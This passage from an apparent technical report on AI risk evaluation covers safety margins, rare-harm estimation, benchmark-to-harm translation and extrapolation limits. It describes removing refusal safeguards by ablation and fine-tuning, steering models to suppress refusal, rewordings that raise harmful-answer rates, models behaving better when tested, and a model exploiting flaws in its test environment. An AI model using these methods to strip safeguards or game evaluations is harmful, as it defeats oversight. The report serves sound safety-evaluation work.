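ln 20 / k ≈ 3 / k.

With a sensitivity of 2, the margin is 1.5 levels and the alert level is 3.5. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the margin is 6 levels, which is more than the threshold, so evaluators would have to flag every model.

These numbers are illustrative. The formal model assumes that tests never give false alarms, and Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations from published reports. The model shows how poor tests lead to large margins, but a company cannot use it to set its own margin.

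### When the margins flag every model

Critics can object that a developer who adds up every possible margin will flag every model. The worked example supports them, because its adjusted threshold of 46 minutes is below the 2 hours that AISI measured at the frontier with a small token budget. The company would therefore flag any new model that kept up with the frontier, and staff who see every release flagged will stop taking the flags seriously. Even full assessments can leave a model flagged. Mowshowitz notes that Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of its thresholds.

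An alert should lead to a closer look, which can shrink the margin. In the example, one rerun with more tokens replaced the largest allowance and cleared the model. Evaluators can measure the largest uncertain effect first, then the next, until the model passes or they run out of time. Google's rule for moving an alert threshold also lets a developer raise one that proves too low. If every model still triggers an alert after this work, either the models are close to the threshold or the tests are too weak to show that they are not, and both are good reasons for caution.

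The reply holds only if the developer has time for the closer look and judges the results honestly. A company under pressure to release could raise its alert threshold after every alarm, and outsiders would have trouble noticing without published numbers. It would help if the company published each allowance with the measurement it was based on, and changed an allowance only when it had a new measurement.

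## Estimating rare harmful behaviour from a small number of trials

When a model has dangerous knowledge but refuses nearly every request for it, the release decision depends on how often it complies. Evaluators usually send the model test requests and count the harmful answers. In a short evaluation they often find none, and how reassuring that is depends on the number of tests and how many people will use the model.

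### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit, the evaluator finds the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

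p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no harmful answers, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, because at any higher rate more than 95% of n-trial tests would produce at least one. A single harmful answer raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times, that rate would produce 30,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. To lower the limit to one expected harmful answer in 100 million uses, the evaluator would need 300 million clean trials, three times the number of uses.

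The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses, so the same model becomes more hazardous as more people use it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur more than 2,500 times a day, but a test of 10,000 messages would have a 99% chance of missing it. For harm so severe that one case is too many, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure in N uses, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a failure rate of one in a million, that chance reaches 63% after a million uses.

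### What the limit assumes

The derivation assumes the trials are independent. An evaluator who collects 100 answers to each of 100 different requests has 10,000 answers, but the repeated answers add little if the danger is concentrated in a few requests. In that case, the test shows only that at most about 3% of real requests are of a kind that readily produces harm, which could still mean 3 million in 100 million uses.

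Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, the worst rewording raised the open model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but fresh samples confirmed the effect. When Angell and colleagues collected 100 answers per request on a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

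The test requests must also resemble real ones. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out, and the model fails on 1% of those. It would then give 10,000 harmful answers in 100 million uses, and no number of trials with the existing test would reveal them. The same assumption fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Finally, the limit assumes that every harmful answer is caught. If an automated judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

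All of these problems can make the stated limit too low. When the assumptions do hold, the rule is conservative, often extremely so.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Counting failures doesn't measure how close a model came to failing in the trials it passed. Angell and colleagues showed how much this can miss by sending 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most likely answer, four of the five answered at most 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, those four had given at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the requests, and the fifth had done so for 99.5%.

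Each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls its elicitation probability. The paper measures this probability for a small set of requests and uses the highest values to forecast how high it will go among the far larger number of requests after release. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

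The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities and rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S(ψ), the share of test requests that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = b − aψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one request in n should reach is (ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns this back into a probability.

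The straight line is justified if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extremes of random samples tend towards. Jones and colleagues argue informally for that form but rely mainly on how well it fits the data.

The method assumes that the exponent of the riskiest request's probability of causing harm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 requests and the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the tenth riskiest, which represents the riskiest in 100, and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by another third gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest request in 10,000. Repeating the step gives 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million. The method therefore forecasts that some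 requests will regularly cause harm after release, even though no request in the test had more than a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 requests and compared it with the results from 10,000 to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful answer. In a separate experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. The table shows the typical factor by which forecasts were too high or too low, calculated from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all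 the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request, dangerous substances | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, dangerous substances | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, dangerous substances | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |
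| Probability for the riskiest instructions, multiple-choice questions | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.3 |

The errors in the last row are probably small because many of the probabilities were already high, and none can exceed 100%. Using more test requests reduced the error. For the riskiest request about dangerous substances, the typical error fell to a factor of about 22 with 1,000 test requests.

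The forecast for the riskiest request was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In the multiple-choice experiment, it was too low 24% of the time. The method therefore overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts. A company could calculate them from the method's errors on earlier models, as with the conformal intervals for predicted benchmark scores.

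Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, which takes only a single pass through the model. This understates the danger because it ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. When a later request reached a 50% chance of a harmful answer but no test request had, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

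The forecast did worse in a later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Such errors arise when the highest scores in the test poorly predict the highest scores after release, for instance because real use includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. The paper's remedy is to train models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, but this would take longer than a release decision usually allows.

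Jones and colleagues also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, so a forecast from 1,000 test requests to 100 million after release would go two orders of magnitude further than they checked. They assumed that requests after release would come from the same source as the test requests, but people who want harmful answers will change their requests until something works.

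### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to measure a single request's elicitation probability. The evaluator alters a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers often, samples from the copy, and corrects for the alteration. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the copy, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the real model would give answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy would. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight, so an answer that the copy gives 2,000 times as often as the real model has a weight of 1/2,000.

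Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries and the altered copy does so once in five. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. Sampling 500 answers from the real model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues made their unsafe copies by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They compared the signals for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed it. To keep the copy close to the original model, they could blend the two models' word choices or switch to the original after the first few words. They chose among these settings using a tenth of the requests.

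On harmful requests, and on ordinary questions that tempt a model to flatter the user or invent facts, the estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison becomes weak below that level, because plain sampling used only 10,000 answers per request. Even if ten of those answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so the comparison does not test the lowest estimates.

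### When the copy misses a route to harm

The formula is unbiased, meaning its errors average out over many runs, but an evaluator with a few days runs it once, and a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the real model can give two kinds of harmful answer, A with probability 0.0001 and B with probability 0.0009, for a true total of 0.001. The altered copy gives A 20% of the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. In 99.5% of runs with 500 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.0001, which is apparently stable but ten times too low. In the remaining runs, B appears with a weight of 90 and the estimate jumps to about 0.18, 180 times too high, which brings the average over many runs to the correct value.

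Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the general formula. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the copy's answers that are harmful. χ² measures how much the copy's mix of harmful answers differs from the real model's, and is zero if the two are the same. With r = 0.2, χ² = 0 and 500 answers, the standard error is 9% of the true value. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that at a rate of one in 10,000. In the example with A and B, χ² is about 16,000 and the standard error is almost 13 times the true value. The evaluator cannot see this from the sample, because the answers that would reveal the problem are the ones the copy almost never gives.

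In independent tests, Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers per estimate. In two categories of harm, where the true rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, the estimates were too low by 31% and 44%. In a third, where the true rate was 0.25%, the estimate was 129% too high. At the two higher rates, plain sampling with the same number of answers has a standard error below 20% of the true rate, so importance sampling probably brought no benefit there.

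Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the real model. It pauses many half-written answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies answers in the small risky groups, drops some in the large safe ones, and adjusts their weights to keep the total correct. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. It is also more accurate than importance sampling when a company widens its definition of harm after the test. In an experiment with a small story-writing model, the wider definition covered about 6.6 times as many outputs. Estimates reused from importance sampling were 58% too low, because the copy had specialised in the narrower kind of harm, while the best versions of the alternative stayed within about 2%.

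For much rarer events, Yang and colleagues train the altered copy's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) until the event becomes common. In tests on a small model, with events as rare as one in a billion, 95% of estimates made from 128 answers each were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. The team mostly tested for the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate its true probability, so the method's accuracy for real harm is unknown. Training each copy also took tens of thousands of sampled texts. In one set of tests, the method was less efficient than plain sampling for an event of one in 10,000 and became more efficient at around one in 30,000.

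### Access to the model and errors by the judge

Activation steering requires the model's weights, and the formula requires the exact probability of each answer under both the model and the copy. Developers and anyone testing an open-weight model have access to all of this. Outside evaluators who can reach a model only through an ordinary interface would have to ask the developer to run the calculation, or rely on plain sampling.

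An automated judge has to decide which answers are harmful, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable model with bad aims might do harm in ways a judge would not detect. If a judge misses half of the harmful answers, and the ones it misses are typical, the estimate is halved.

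Wrongly flagging harmless answers matters most when harm is rare. If a judge flags one harmless answer in 10,000, plain sampling will show a rate of at least one in 10,000 even for a perfectly safe model. Importance sampling can magnify the error. In the example with a true rate of 0.0001, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.25, because the real model refuses slightly more often than the copy. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 answers, it adds 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true rate. An evaluator can easily catch this by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights. Harmful answers that the judge missed are harder to find, because they are scattered among the hundreds it passed.

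### Three methods on one case

Suppose a company expects 100 million requests on a sensitive subject in the first months after release. It has one day, a sample of realistic requests from a trial with early users, and enough computing power to generate and judge 10,000 answers. The numbers below are invented, and the extreme-value forecast comes from the worked example.

| Method | What it needs | What it yields in a day | Which way it errs |
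|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Ordinary access and 10,000 different requests, one answer each | No harmful answers, so at most 30,000 in 100 million uses with 95% confidence | Far too high for a safe model; too low if the requests are unlike real ones or the judge misses harm |
| Extreme-value forecast | Word probabilities from the model for 1,000 requests, and one fixed harmful answer to look for | About 130 harmful answers in 100 million uses, and a 6.5% chance of harm for the riskiest request in a million | Slightly towards too high in the original tests, but too low if real use includes new kinds of request; leaves out other wordings |
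| Importance sampling | The weights, an unsafe copy, and 500 answers to each of 20 requests | An average rate of 2 in 100,000 on those 20 requests, or 2,000 harmful answers if they are typical | Usually too low if the copy misses a route to harm; too high if the judge flags refusals |

The figure of 130 is the sum of the fitted probabilities over all requests. About four fifths of it comes from requests between the riskiest in 1,000 and the riskiest in a million, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. The sum counts only one wording of one harmful answer, so the true total should be higher. The importance-sampling figure covers every wording but only 20 requests. By the exact version of the rule of three, finding no dangerous requests among 20 would still allow up to 14% of real requests to be dangerous.

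Only the limit of 30,000 has a stated probability, so a cautious company should not replace it with either of the smaller estimates. Still, if the company could tolerate no more than 100 harmful answers, both smaller estimates exceed that, and it has reason to strengthen the safeguards without waiting for more tests. If it could tolerate 5,000, both estimates are encouraging, but neither rules out a higher figure.

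With more computing capacity, the company could combine the two methods. It would use importance sampling to estimate each request's elicitation probability for any harmful wording, then use the extreme-value line to extend those probabilities to untested requests. Sampling 500 answers for each of 200 requests would take 100,000 answers. Angell and colleagues tried a simpler version of this. They estimated the risk of 30% of their reworded requests and used the results, without a fitted tail, to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

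## From test score to likely harm

Compute screens, predicted scores, trend projections and refusal tests all produce numbers, but none of them measures harm. A model that scores 80% on a biology test might still help nobody make a weapon if the people who want one lack a laboratory or the skills to work in one. To estimate harm, an evaluator has to know who would use the model for an attack, what else they would need, how often they would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do. A company cannot measure all this in a few days, so it relies on shortcuts.

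### Knowledge tests as a stand-in for skill

The most common shortcut is to use a written test as a measure of practical ability. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), for example, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are generally harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, and a computer can mark the answers.

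Like Anthropic's rule-out evaluations, such a test is most informative when a model does badly, because a model that knows less virology than the experts probably can't coach a novice through expert work. Companies could use this reasoning until models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks, according to a researcher's account of lessons from a laboratory trial (METR, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, a score too high to rule out danger.

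Knowledge scores also don't measure how a model responds to harmful requests. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. It separately measured each model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get harmful help, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they complied. Ranking the models by knowledge alone would therefore give a poor ranking of hazard.

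Jin and colleagues used an AI judge for the last two measures and compared it with three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge scored resistance 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which makes models look safer. It also scored the harmfulness of answers 18.4 points higher, which makes models look more dangerous. The judge agreed with the experts more closely on the ranking of cases than on their scores, so the team used it to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

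### Multiplying knowledge by willingness

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine knowledge and willingness in one number:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy on WMDP.

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. For biology, the toolkit sends 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and an AI judge decides whether each reply complies. To measure accuracy, the toolkit uses whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even when the model would otherwise refuse.

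The toolkit then removes the model's safeguards and repeats the measurement. It can fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or use refusal ablation, which edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability from the first measurement to the second. The gap matters most for open-weight models, because their users can make the same changes.

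On the biology questions, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 models rose from about 55% to about 85% as their size increased from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% with safeguards and as high as 95% without them. The product of accuracy and compliance therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size. One original model with 70 billion parameters was an exception because it complied more often. With 95% compliance, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the versions with safeguards would miss nearly all of this difference.

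Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a proxy, because its knowledge score comes from harmless questions. If a model is worse at answering dangerous questions, the formula overstates the model's capability, which is safer than understating it.

Multiplying the two rates can also underestimate the hazard, because the product is only reliable if willingness and knowledge are unrelated. Suppose a model complies with half of all dangerous requests and is able to answer half of them correctly. The product is 0.25, but the share of requests that it actually answers correctly could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how much the two halves overlap. A cautious evaluator can use the smaller of the two rates, 0.5 here, because the overlap cannot exceed it.

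Guessing also distorts the comparison between models. A model that guessed every answer on a four-choice test would score about 25%, so with full compliance its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. A standard correction for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%. The largest model's score is then twice the smallest's, up from about one and a half times before the correction.

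### Asking experts what a score means

A company still cannot tell from a product of 0.81 how many attacks to expect. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to fill this gap by asking experts to translate benchmark results into probabilities.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers chose five exercises that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder and estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to the model could create working malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated the chance without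 AI at 25%.

The experts had 15 minutes per exercise. They read the material, made an estimate, discussed it in a small group, and then revised it. The workshop took two hours, which is quick enough for a release decision.

Seven experts finished the workshop, and Murray and colleagues excluded two for misunderstanding the question. For the hardest exercise, the remaining five gave final estimates of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The two low estimates came from a discussion group that thought isolated exercises showed little about the messy work of real malware development. The other group gave the three high estimates because it thought a model this skilled would greatly help criminals with limited technical ability. The average is 58%, about 12 percentage points from the nearest individual estimate.

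In the pilot, the low group's figures are described as a conservative lower bound, the least help a model would give. For a release decision, though, the conservative choice is the high group's 75%, which is three times the chance without AI.

A larger project puts such probabilities into a full calculation of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack with the formula

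expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold, to $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an evaluator who underestimates each factor by 30% gets a total that is less than a quarter of the true value.

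Nine of the 43 experts the team approached estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, a process that takes weeks or months. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities. Their disagreement about attackers and damage grew as the benchmark task got harder, so the method is least certain for the strongest models.

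To save time, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimates implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts. If the human experts were right, the quick version of the method seems to underestimate risk. The team advises against using any of its exact numbers for decisions yet.

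The ranges that experts give reflect only their uncertainty within the bounds of the risk model, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's general approach. If the model leaves out a type of attack, even the top of the range will be too low.

### What happened in the laboratory

In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested directly whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were turned off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. The main measure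 was how many completed three core tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

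Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices use models of the same generation to attempt difficult biology problems on paper or on a computer.

| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Eight weeks |
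| Estimated effect of AI | 4.16 times as accurate | 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four written tests where the researchers could compare them, but most novices failed in the laboratory with or without AI.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the main result includes a success rate 2.62 times as high in the AI group as in the other group, which would raise 6.6% to about 17%. A conservative estimate for models of that generation would start from the higher figure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that a large effect was unlikely.

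Experts had not predicted the result. Before it came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
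|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the subject best, made the least accurate estimates. Their error was in the safe direction, but it is a reason for caution about any method that relies on experts to convert test scores into success rates.

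Respondents to the same survey also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold rise in the success rate therefore raised the median forecast only about fourfold. But people disagreed widely about the starting probability. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

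### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

How long the laboratory result will hold depends on why the novices failed. Better models may not help much if the novices lacked hands-on skill, but the next generation might help if the problem was bad advice from the models.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and that others had used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high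 as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

However, current models still have trouble with practical judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced user could give such hints, so part of the shortfall may be an elicitation problem.

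### Software on the job

Software is the other field where direct measurement has contradicted expectations. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. AI was allowed on a random selection of the tasks, and tasks where it was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

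Companies use their employees' impressions as evidence in release decisions, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. The developers in METR's trial overestimated how useful AI was, which is the safer mistake when judging hazard. But one trial with early-2025 tools cannot show that employees always err that way.

Later evidence from software is harder to interpret. METR published a follow-up in February 2026 but called its results "very weak evidence", according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. METR was concerned that the participants or tasks might not have been typical. The review also describes Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output.

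Reports from inside AI companies in late 2026 are mixed. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks implies a time horizon of only about two to four hours in daily work. That is far below METR's benchmark estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up development there.

These findings are compatible because a company can give agents the tasks they do best and discard the failures, if checking the agents' output takes little work.

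### Can the gap serve as a safety margin?

If benchmarks always overstate practical ability, a score below the threshold is safer than it looks, and the evaluator needs no extra margin when estimating real-world ability from it. METR relied partly on this argument in its 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it counted models' weaker performance in messy real settings as a reason to consider a 20-hour time horizon safe. METR's productivity trial, published a few months earlier, also suggested that benchmarks overstate practical ability.

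The LabBench results and OpenAI's figures for daily work are still evidence of such a gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found scientists use AI heavily but benefit less from it in the laboratory.

A safety margin, however, should be based on the smallest plausible gap, not the average one. In biology, the central estimates of AI's effect were 4.16 on written tasks and 1.42 in the laboratory, which suggests a gap of about threefold. But the interval for written tasks starts at 2.63, and the laboratory interval ends at 2.62. A cautious evaluator therefore could not rule out that there was almost no gap, although the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different outcomes.

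The people in a trial may also get less from a model than a determined attacker would. In the study of written tasks, models working alone often did better than novices using them. METR notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. In the laboratory trial, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

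The argument is weakest in cybersecurity, because there an agent can do the work itself. The work takes no manual skill, the agent can use the same commands in a test as in an attack, and a failed attempt often has few consequences. Murray and colleagues' larger study cites cases from 2025 in which AI gave attackers meaningful help. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's test environment, although nobody had set this as an exercise, and OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. Real networks may still be harder to attack than exercises, as the more sceptical experts in SaferAI's pilot argued. That possibility is a reason to measure the difference for each new generation of models, because a company that assumes a gap could miss a hazard.

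METR's researcher proposes a way to do this without delaying every release. Independent teams would run laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and companies would use the results to interpret the quick benchmarks they run in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal works only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected. A company that has published a model's weights cannot do that, so it has to allow for the possibility that its benchmarks do not overstate the danger at all.

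## Whether rules of thumb hold outside the range they were fitted on

A rule fitted to past AI models usually works for a new model that resembles them. Release decisions are hardest for models unlike the earlier ones, such as one that scores higher than any before it. Evaluators cannot tell from the old data whether the rule still holds for such a model. They can only check how well it predicted earlier models when those were new, and state which kinds of model they have checked it on.

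A fitted rule can fail on a new model in four ways. The model's score may lie outside the range of the data used to fit the rule. A new training method may have changed the relation between the quick measurement and the slow one. The test may have reached its ceiling, so better models no longer score much higher. Finally, the developer may have chosen which scores to publish.

### Scores beyond the data

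Take again the company that predicts its four-week evaluation from a one-day test, using the line

full score = 5 + 0.9 × quick score.

The twelve earlier models averaged 30 on the quick test and scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 4. For a new model with a quick score of x, the allowance for a one-sided 95% bound is

1.81 × 4 × √(1 + 1/12 + (x − 30)²/1584).

The 1 under the root covers the new model's scatter around the line, the 1/12 covers uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope has little effect on the prediction near the average, but the effect grows with distance from the average.

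| Quick score | Predicted full score | Allowance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.4 | 58.4 |
| 70 | 68 | 10.5 | 78.5 |
| 90 | 86 | 13.3 | 99.3 |

The interval widens fairly slowly because the formula assumes that one straight line describes all models, including untested ones. Suppose that none of the twelve models scored above 50 on the quick test, and that each extra point beyond 50 corresponds to 1.5 more points on the full evaluation. Models with a quick score of 70 would then average 80 on the full evaluation, above the upper bound of 78.5. The company's bound would be too low for about two thirds of such models, although it is supposed to be too low for only one in twenty.

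More data from models below 50 would make this worse. With a thousand such models, the company would know the slope in that range almost exactly, and its upper bound at 70 would fall to about 74.6.

### When new models are unlike the old ones

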